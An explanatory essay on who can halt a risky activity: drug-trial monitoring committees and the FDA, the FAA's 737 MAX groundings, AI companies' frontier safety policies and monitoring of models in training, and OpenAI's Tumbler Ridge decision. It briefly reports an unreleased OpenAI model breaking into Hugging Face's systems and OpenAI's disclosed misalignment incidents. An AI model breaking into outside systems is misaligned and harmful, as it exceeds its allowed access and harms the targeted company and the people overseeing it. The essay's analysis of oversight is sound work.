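Many trials give a new drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an older treatment to another. Patients and doctors usually do not know who is in which group, because knowing might affect how they report or treat symptoms. A data monitoring committee, mostly outside doctors plus a statistician, compares the groups while the trial is running, in case the drug is doing harm. The FDA describes how these committees should work in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), guidance that was still a draft in July 2026.

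The sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, appoints and pays the members. They should have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. They discuss the results for each group in a closed session with the statistician who prepared the figures, and normally nobody else sees those results. They then recommend that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or stop the trial, and pass on only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the final decision and must promptly tell the FDA if it ends a trial over safety.

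The FDA strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for certain emergency research without patients' consent.

This arrangement makes a recommendation hard to dismiss. A sponsor that hopes to sell the drug has no comparison of its own with which to dispute the recommendation, and the FDA may later ask for the committee's records. The committee's members, like the independent technical authority proposed for NASA after the Columbia accident, have no responsibility for the schedule. But they may know less about the drug than the people who designed the trial. The FDA acknowledges this problem and suggests open sessions, where the sponsor can answer questions without seeing how the groups compare.

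### A stopping boundary agreed in advance

A committee that checks the results several times has several chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups in standard errors, a unit based on how much the difference typically varies by chance. If a drug has no effect, a single comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. If the committee makes five evenly spaced comparisons and stops the trial at the first difference that large, the chance of wrongly stopping rises to about 14%.

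In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls at each look. For five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the boundary at look *k* is

$$z_k = 2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}$$

| Look | Share of the data collected | Standard errors needed to stop | Chance of a difference that large if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
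| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The last column adds up to more than 5% because the same fluke can exceed the boundary at more than one look. Of 1,000 trials of useless drugs, about 50 would cross this boundary, compared with about 140 if the committee used 1.96 every time. The final threshold is only slightly above 1.96, so the early looks make a working drug only slightly harder to detect. But a drug that works moderately well will rarely cross the boundary early, so patients on the placebo wait longer for it.

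That wait is reasonable because early results swing widely, and a trial that stops with 40% of its data has had less time to reveal side effects. The FDA advises that committees can usually stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test drugs that doctors were already prescribing to steady patients' heartbeats after a heart attack. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board found that the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had crossed its boundary for harm. The board recommended stopping both, and the institute did. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking those drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo.

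In a simple comparison, that difference is about 3.9 standard errors, enough to cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the second look but not at the first. A board that required 4.56 standard errors for harm as well as benefit could therefore have left patients on drugs that more than doubled their risk of death. Individual doctors would have struggled to notice the danger, because some patients die suddenly after a heart attack whatever they take.

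Requiring less evidence of harm to halt a trial leads to more false alarms, and a needless halt may deprive patients of a useful drug for years. The FDA therefore wants committees to weigh signs of harm against signs of benefit, so they need to see data on both. If a drug seems to be working, a committee may reasonably wait for a more precise estimate of a side effect. It can also recommend a restriction, such as lowering the dose or excluding patients at particular risk.

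### Vioxx and the two offices of the FDA

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. In one of its trials, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older drug, naproxen, and Merck later added this to the label. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference might have come from naproxen preventing heart attacks rather than Vioxx causing them. In September 2004 the safety board of a placebo-controlled trial recommended ending the trial because more patients on Vioxx than on placebo were having heart attacks and strokes. Merck then withdrew the drug worldwide.

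A trial's safety board, not the FDA, made the recommendation that ended Vioxx's sales. At a congressional hearing that November, critics alleged that the agency had been too slow to act on evidence it obtained in 2001. In *Drug Safety* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the FDA's decisions on several other drugs.

The FDA's Office of New Drugs approved drugs and decided what to do if they later appeared harmful. The Office of Drug Safety analysed reports of harm from drugs on sale, but it could only advise. The approving office had 715 staff and the safety office had 106. Fees from drug companies paid for about half of the approving office's spending and came with deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In 2004 the safety office's main monitoring division completed about 600 analyses, but started only 7% of them on its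 own initiative. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years.

The GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for when to change a label, restrict a drug or withdraw it. The safety office did not track its recommendations or what happened to them, and could not give the GAO a summary of those it made in 2004. Several of its staff described their analyses as falling into a "black hole". The head of the approving office conceded that its staff probably did not explain why they rejected some of the advice.

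The FDA replied that the two offices were equal partners and cooperated in the vast majority of cases. It also objected to being faulted for the difficulty of weighing risks and benefits with imperfect data. The GAO agreed that the task was difficult but thought this made clear procedures more important. The GAO had studied only four drugs in depth and did not judge the science, so its findings cannot show how often the FDA made the wrong decision.

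A more powerful safety office would probably not have halted Vioxx in 2001. That year the office concluded that reports from doctors and patients could not establish that the drug was causing heart attacks, because many older people with arthritis have them anyway. A new trial could have answered the question, but the FDA had no general power to make a company run one after approval. It could withdraw a drug's approval but rarely did, so in practice it often advised the company, as the safety office advised its colleagues. In all ten safety withdrawals between 2000 and the GAO's review, the manufacturer removed the drug voluntarily.

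### When the safety office was overruled

The GAO described three other cases, which had different outcomes. In March 2004 safety staff recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, for Bextra, a competitor of Merck's Vioxx, because its risk of severe skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. The approving office asked for another analysis and agreed about five months later. The following year, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, partly because of these reactions. On this record, the safety staff's advice was sound and the delay was harmful.

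The safety staff's advice on Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, was more doubtful. In 2002 they recommended withdrawing it because of 16 American cases of acute liver failure. A panel of senior FDA staff thought the drug was the likely cause in only two of them. Outside liver specialists found some possible cases but no definite ones. The safety office's director also disagreed with the recommendation. An advisory committee then voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks, and the FDA kept it on sale with stronger warnings. If the safety staff had been able to order a halt, they might have taken a useful drug away from patients.

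But the approving office had not let the safety staff present their analysis to that committee. Its managers thought the work lacked scientific merit, which was a good reason to rebut it at the meeting, where the outside experts could have compared the two arguments. The committee might well have voted the same way after hearing both, and that vote would have been better evidence.

In February 2004, the FDA similarly stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting an analysis that linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approving office considered the analysis too preliminary and wanted outside experts to reclassify the cases. The epidemiologist agreed that reclassifying them would be useful but warned that it would take months. In the meantime, the epidemiologist recommended discouraging the use of all but one of the drugs in depressed children. The later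 review also found a higher risk, and the FDA called for a boxed warning that October. Two senior FDA officials told the GAO that restricting the presentation had been a mistake.

The FDA had created two ways to settle such disputes, but by February 2006 nobody had used either. One was a Drug Safety Oversight Board, which included managers responsible for both approval and safety and could only make recommendations to the director of the FDA's drug centre. The other let an employee ask for a panel to review a decision. The director helped decide whether to convene a panel, chose its chair and made the final decision on its advice.

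### What Congress changed in 2007

In May 2007 the GAO told Congress, in testimony also titled *Drug Safety* (2007), that the FDA still needed to do more. That September, President Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The FDA could now require a company to run a new study or trial when a safety concern emerged after approval, and could fine companies that failed to comply. It could also order label changes and require companies to restrict how they distributed dangerous drugs. Congress told the agency to build a system for finding harms in large sets of medical records, so it would depend less on voluntary reports.

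The act set a timetable for label changes. Once the FDA notifies a company of a new risk, the company has 30 days to propose a change or object. Discussions may last another 30 days unless the FDA extends them. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order and the company has 15 days to comply, for a total of about 90 days. The timetable does not cover the argument inside the FDA before it notifies the company, and that argument accounted for the five months in Bextra's case.

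Congress had also considered proposals for a safety office independent of the one that approved drugs, but the act did not create one. An independent office would not have had to criticise its own earlier approvals, but it would have seen less evidence of a drug's benefits, and the Arava case suggests that reviewers who concentrate on harm can give it too much weight. The new power to require trials was more useful in a case like Vioxx, where neither office had the evidence it needed.

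### The 737 MAX: an estimate after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The FAA had certified the plane, but its certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash, according to the first of several reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). A second review found that weak certification and delegation processes had hindered the FAA's oversight of Boeing (Department of Transportation OIG).

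In November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the nose pitched down in this way. Its staff then estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. In its *Final Committee Report*, the House Transportation Committee put the analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

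The estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by thousands of planes that Boeing had yet to build. If 4,800 planes each flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. The roughly 300 planes in service that winter would fly for a combined 136 years between the first crash and 12 April. On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the correction was about 1.4%.

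The second crash came less than five months after the first, so the true risk was probably much higher than the FAA had estimated, though the FAA may have been very unlucky. The estimate depended on how well pilots would cope with the fault, and the inspector general later found that the FAA lacked data on how pilots react in abnormal situations. The Columbian, reporting on an outside review of the FAA's method, noted that the method turned subjective judgements into very precise probabilities. The estimate misled officials even when they followed it.

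### Three days in March 2019

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office, which oversaw Boeing, recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the accident looked similar to the earlier MAX crash, Wallace reported for CNN. Officials in Seattle and at headquarters decided to wait for better data. On 12 March an engineer drafted an analysis that put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An FAA official took this to mean a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to Shepardson of Reuters. The engineer never finished the draft, and managers did not review it, NBC San Diego reported.

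China grounded its MAX planes on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. That evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had found no basis for grounding the plane. Canada grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights, and the United States followed a few hours later. The FAA cited the same data and new evidence from the crash site.

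The FAA said in its defence that it had wanted enough information to make an informed decision. The inspector general's 2023 report partly supports this, in a passage quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The agency received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but it had too little detail to compare with the Lion Air crash. Officials were also hearing that the plane's configuration suggested MCAS was not the cause. The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident.

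CNN reported that managers had overridden the engineers, while AVweb thought they had simply waited for data. The difference mattered little to passengers, since the planes kept flying either way. It matters more for judging the FAA, because the engineers gave their views as individuals and the agency had no documented process for deciding when such advice should lead to a grounding.

A 25% chance of an accident in 60 days is about 0.5% a day. If a crash would cost $2 billion, each day of flying carried an expected loss of about $10 million, and a temporary grounding was worthwhile if it cost less than that per day. The real cost of the grounding is hard to establish. The Australian radio station 2LT reported that it lasted 20 months and cost Boeing over $20 billion, which is about $33 million a day. But Boeing would have had to pay part of that even without a grounding, because the MAX's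 design needed correcting.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX until it had read the flight recorders, then lifted the order if MCAS was not to blame. A short grounding might have been hard to end, because the agency would have had to reassure the public and foreign regulators without a full explanation of the crash. Airlines might then have had to cancel flights for weeks over an unrelated accident. But officials already knew that the software needed correcting and that Boeing had not finished the work, so they had much less reason to presume the plane safe than after a single unexplained crash.

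China was the first country to ground the MAX, even though it had the world's largest MAX fleet and a halt was expensive there. It had not led the plane's original certification, so it had less of its own work to question than the FAA, which had to reconsider a plane it had certified. The FDA's Office of New Drugs was in a similar position to the FAA when it had to reconsider drugs it had approved.

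The inspector general made seven recommendations in 2023, which HSToday lists, and the FAA accepted them all. The first was to document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. The FAA was quicker in January 2024. According to *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, it grounded 171 planes the day after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. This is only weak evidence that its decisions had improved, because a missing panel was much easier to understand than a software fault and inspectors could check each plane within hours.

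## How AI companies assigned the power to halt a release, 2023 to 2026

The FAA agreed to document how it decides on a grounding only after the two MAX crashes, whereas AI companies began writing such rules before any comparable accident. They publish these rules in frontier safety policies, where each company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

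AI companies write and interpret the policies that assign the power to halt a release, and they can change them. Some governments now require large developers to publish a framework, but each company still chooses who recommends a halt and who makes the decision.

### One release under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. A High model makes known kinds of severe harm more likely, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could cause unprecedented kinds of harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

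Suppose a new model appears able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would put it at OpenAI's High level. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has reached the level or needs deeper study. Staff then report on the planned safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users ask. The group assesses the remaining risk and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept that risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

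The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest better ones or narrower conditions of release. Its listed options do not include simply recommending against release, and it must try to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Advice to wait until a safeguard works can still delay a release for as long as a refusal would, if the decision-maker accepts it.

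Whoever decides whether to halt a release does not have to accept the advisers' recommendation or wait for it. OpenAI's executives may decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The rule could save time in an emergency, when an AI company might otherwise have to wait for a consultation to finish, as TEPCO nearly did at Fukushima. But it also lets executives release a model without advice. A narrower rule would let them halt at once but require the group's written view before releasing a model. American nuclear guidance makes a similar distinction between declaring an emergency and ending one.

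The July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, a rating of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommended removing OpenAI executives' power to override the company's advisory group. The group would then make the decision, but it would not be independent, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, as well as the chair, who has the final say within the group. A group appointed by the board would probably be a better check, even if it could still only advise.

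If a danger develops quickly, the group can review it on a fast track while its chair coordinates an immediate response with executives. OpenAI set no time limit for this, unlike the American rules for reactor emergencies. If safeguards on a model already in use seem to be failing, OpenAI promises in the framework to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but does not specify who would withdraw the model.

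OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much faster rule for the company's own laboratories. Software monitors models during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

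Staff need evidence of safety to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers needed evidence of danger to stop the Challenger launch. One weakness is that OpenAI's description does not specify which team must act, so each team may wait for the others, as people did in the bystander experiments.

### Who is consulted and who is told

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives nobody outside the company a right to be consulted. The advisory group may ask for independent opinions, and the company may bring in outside testers when it thinks a release needs them. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. The company does not promise to tell the public when executives reject that recommendation, or to tell the board's committee before a release. The board could still reverse a decision it learned of afterwards,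 but users might already have the model by then.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also requires staff to check whether the law obliges them to report a safety incident and, if so, to notify the authorities by the deadline. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers only risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

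OpenAI also began publishing incidents in which its models misbehaved. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report these to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI said it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wanted to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other companies. Until it has those criteria, the judgement of a few employees largely determines what outsiders learn.

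### A week to test GPT-4o

The advisory group can only judge the evidence it receives, and the company's schedule affects how much evidence there is. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigned hands-on testing to a Preparedness team. The company launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the team had compressed its safety tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before knowing the results. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

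The tests covered catastrophic risks, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o posed one, so a longer study might well have reached the same conclusion. The episode is more useful as evidence about roles, because the testers had a duty to assess the model but no control over the launch date. Executives could therefore limit the evidence without rejecting a recommendation. Under the 2025 text, the advisory group can ask for deeper tests, but executives can still go ahead before those tests are complete.

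In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it at all. The cost-loss rule supports that objection, because the company would bear only part of the harm from an accident.

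It also became less clear in 2026 who assesses releases. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the company did move the testers into product groups, the experiments on the mum effect suggest they might find it harder to report problems their own colleagues had caused.

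### Is the 2025 framework still in force?

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the 2025 levels in September, so it had not yet replaced the framework.

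A model called Astra exposed a gap in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

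On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

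That sequence could be consistent with the 2025 rule, since a halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But unlike a reactor operator, who cannot set the standard for restarting after an accident, OpenAI decides what counts as adequate and therefore how long a halt lasts.

OpenAI's later account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is dated 18 November 2026. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before public release. The Future of Life Institute had asked in July for checks before wide internal use, so the first review is an improvement. However, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 text the group reviews every release the framework covers. The change could mean that the group has lost part of its role, or only that not every routine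 decision during development needs its attention.

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Until February 2026, under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company could release a model. Staff first assessed what the model could do and whether its safeguards were sufficient, and other employees could comment on the reports. Before going ahead, the two executives had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

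This duty required the executives to notify the board before a release, which OpenAI's framework does not. They did not have to consult the board, because they could proceed without waiting for a reply. Naming an officer also gave employees a specific person to warn. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he could hardly be as detached from its models as the independent authority that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA.

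The Trust has since gained some powers. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. These changes make the Trust better informed, but they do not let it stop a release. To do that, it would have to work through the directors it elects, which would probably be too slow if a launch were days away.

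In February 2026 Anthropic revised its internal policy on reporting breaches and protecting those who report them, and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help an employee who notices an odd test result but isn't sure enough to accuse a colleague.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these breaches posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That reason is plausible, but the same company missed the deadline, judged how much the lapse mattered and loosened the rule.

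### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards fell short of its policy's requirements. But version 2 of the policy said that Anthropic might lower those requirements if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It listed the most demanding safeguards as recommendations, and Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own until it had them.

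Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons. First, the company had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Second, governments had been slower to act on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protecting models from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

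Uncertain thresholds are a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one, it added the safeguards anyway, so the rule still worked inside the company. The uncertainty did weaken its attempt to persuade others, because it could not show them clear evidence of danger.

The argument about acting alone is stronger. Under the cost-loss rule, a company that expects its rivals to continue needs more evidence before a pause is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a halt that cost $2 million and prevented $40 million of harm was worthwhile if the chance of an accident was above 5%. If rivals would go on to cause three-quarters of that harm anyway, the halt prevents only $10 million of harm and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%.

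But this applies only to harms that a rival's model would also cause, such as helping someone build a weapon. If Anthropic's own model might break out of its test environment, pausing work on it prevents that accident whatever other companies do. Most of Anthropic's objections would not have applied to a promise limited to dangers of this kind.

Anthropic's review of the old policy also contains evidence in favour of binding rules. The company says that having to put safeguards in place before launching a model made it develop them faster and led it to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. Version 3 relies more on publicity. Anthropic must publish safety goals, grade its own progress, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review these public reports in some circumstances. By April it had met two of its goals, one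 of which was to launch some ambitious security and safety projects. Launching a project is much easier than showing that a safeguard works, so this is little evidence of whether public goals can replace a requirement.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unpersuaded and wrote of a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

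In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, a freedom it had always had. A promise to pause adds something only when executives would rather continue, which is also when outsiders have most reason to want one. Several AI companies have since supported a joint pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they made it conditional on agreement between companies in several countries, including China. None offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

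### Google DeepMind and three other companies

Google DeepMind's staff test models for early signs of dangerous abilities and prepare a plan when they find them. Before general release, they must also write a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version of the company's framework required approval from the "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and gave three councils as examples, two in Google DeepMind and one in Google as a whole. It did not specify which of them would decide if they disagreed. The company also said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model posed a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety.

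The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that it "remains unclear" which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. The institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive in charge of risk and an independent audit. Google DeepMind may have settled this in private rules, but an employee who sees a danger needs to know which of its councils to approach, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has ever refused a release.

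Meta, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) also published frameworks. The table lists the roles and halting rules in their 2025 texts and the grades the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2026. The institute did not grade Microsoft.

| Company | Who decides | Rule for halting | Grade for safety framework | Grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists review the remaining risk | No release at the high level of risk, and no further development at the critical level | C− | D+ |
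| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates, on a written recommendation | Pause development and release if the company cannot reduce a risk enough | – | – |
| xAI | No clear decider, though "risk owners" look after particular hazards | Possible temporary shutdown in an emergency | D | F |

Microsoft's rule comes closest to the American nuclear plant's separation between the person who recommends and the person who decides. The important difference is that at Microsoft both work for the company. The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. A threshold that nobody is assigned to act on is like the stop button at Davis station, which nobody was responsible for pressing.

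### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores reflect only written commitments, so a company could score well for a strong procedure it ignored, or badly despite following a good one it never published.

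The Future of Life Institute looked at companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its panel of seven experts used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that some companies answered. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework and a B for governance and accountability. In the same categories, OpenAI received a C+ and a C, and Google DeepMind received a C and a C−. The panel finished collecting evidence before OpenAI paused training and revised its procedures that summer.

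Neither grade separately measures who can halt a release. Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing. Responsibility for risk is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks grade, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give it. The institute's written findings are more useful here than its letter grades. They identify an override at OpenAI and the lack of a named decision-maker at Google DeepMind. Each company could correct its problem by changing a few lines of its policy.

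## The Tumbler Ridge account: when safety staff want to alert the police

Frontier safety policies cover what an AI model might be able to do, but in June 2025 OpenAI's staff faced a possibly dangerous ChatGPT user who was writing about gun violence. Some of them wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company closed the account but did not report the user. In February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

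### From the first flag to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that an automated system had detected the user and passed the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to the letter, they found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police.

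The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). Some of them recommended doing so, as The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) also reports. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered making a report but has not published a record of who argued for what.

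Mother Jones magazine, which obtained some of the conversations, reported that OpenAI banned the account because the user had discussed attacking a famous, real shopping mall (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). She also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users failed to detect. The company found that account only after her name became public.

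On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI met British Columbia officials the next day at a previously arranged meeting and did not mention her account, according to the province, as reported in Seek Your Sounds. The day after the meeting, the company asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Even if the reviewers had won the argument for alerting the police in June, they might first have had to find out whom to call. American reactor operators must arrange such contacts in advance.

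### The case for a high threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if their conversations showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary later said that the revised criteria allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, which suggests that reviewers had been looking for all three. If Mother Jones is right about the mall, the reviewers had found a target.

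A high threshold protects people who write violent things without intending violence, perhaps because they are angry or writing fiction. Heidi Tworek, a historian and policy scholar at the University of British Columbia, pointed out in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) that many people say "I'm going to kill them" rhetorically. She said social media companies have no general duty to report harmful posts because of worries about over-reporting and the policing of vulnerable groups. OpenAI raised a similar concern, that police can cause distress by turning up at a user's door.

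The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI did not report the user because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" (The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*). That would be a poor reason for ignoring this user, but the number of reports does matter in setting the threshold for reporting.

The cost-loss rule gives a rough threshold for referring users to the police. Suppose that each referral costs $20,000 in police time and harm to harmless users, that an attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge costs $100 million, and that a referral would prevent one attack in four. Referring is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 1,250 referred users would otherwise attack, even though nearly every referral would be a false alarm. If the police received so many referrals that they could prevent only one attack in 40, the threshold would rise to 1 in 125.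 OpenAI could not have worked out the threshold alone, because it depends on how many referrals the police can follow up.

Requiring the danger to be imminent is harder to defend. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. Waiting for better evidence can make sense only if more evidence will arrive, as it does for an official watching a hurricane. When OpenAI closed the account, it lost its ability to monitor the user, or thought it had. A company that bans someone for planning violence will usually learn nothing more, so it should decide whether to alert the police using the evidence it already has.

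### Who made the decision?

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a new allegation in thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or a subordinate made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

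Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any part. In the statement that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators recommended alerting the police.

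No court has ruled on any of this. The two sides agree that staff reviewed the account and that the company considered telling the police but did not. The claim that some reviewers wanted to alert the police is also well supported, though only by press reports and the plaintiffs. OpenAI flatly denies the allegation that global affairs was involved.

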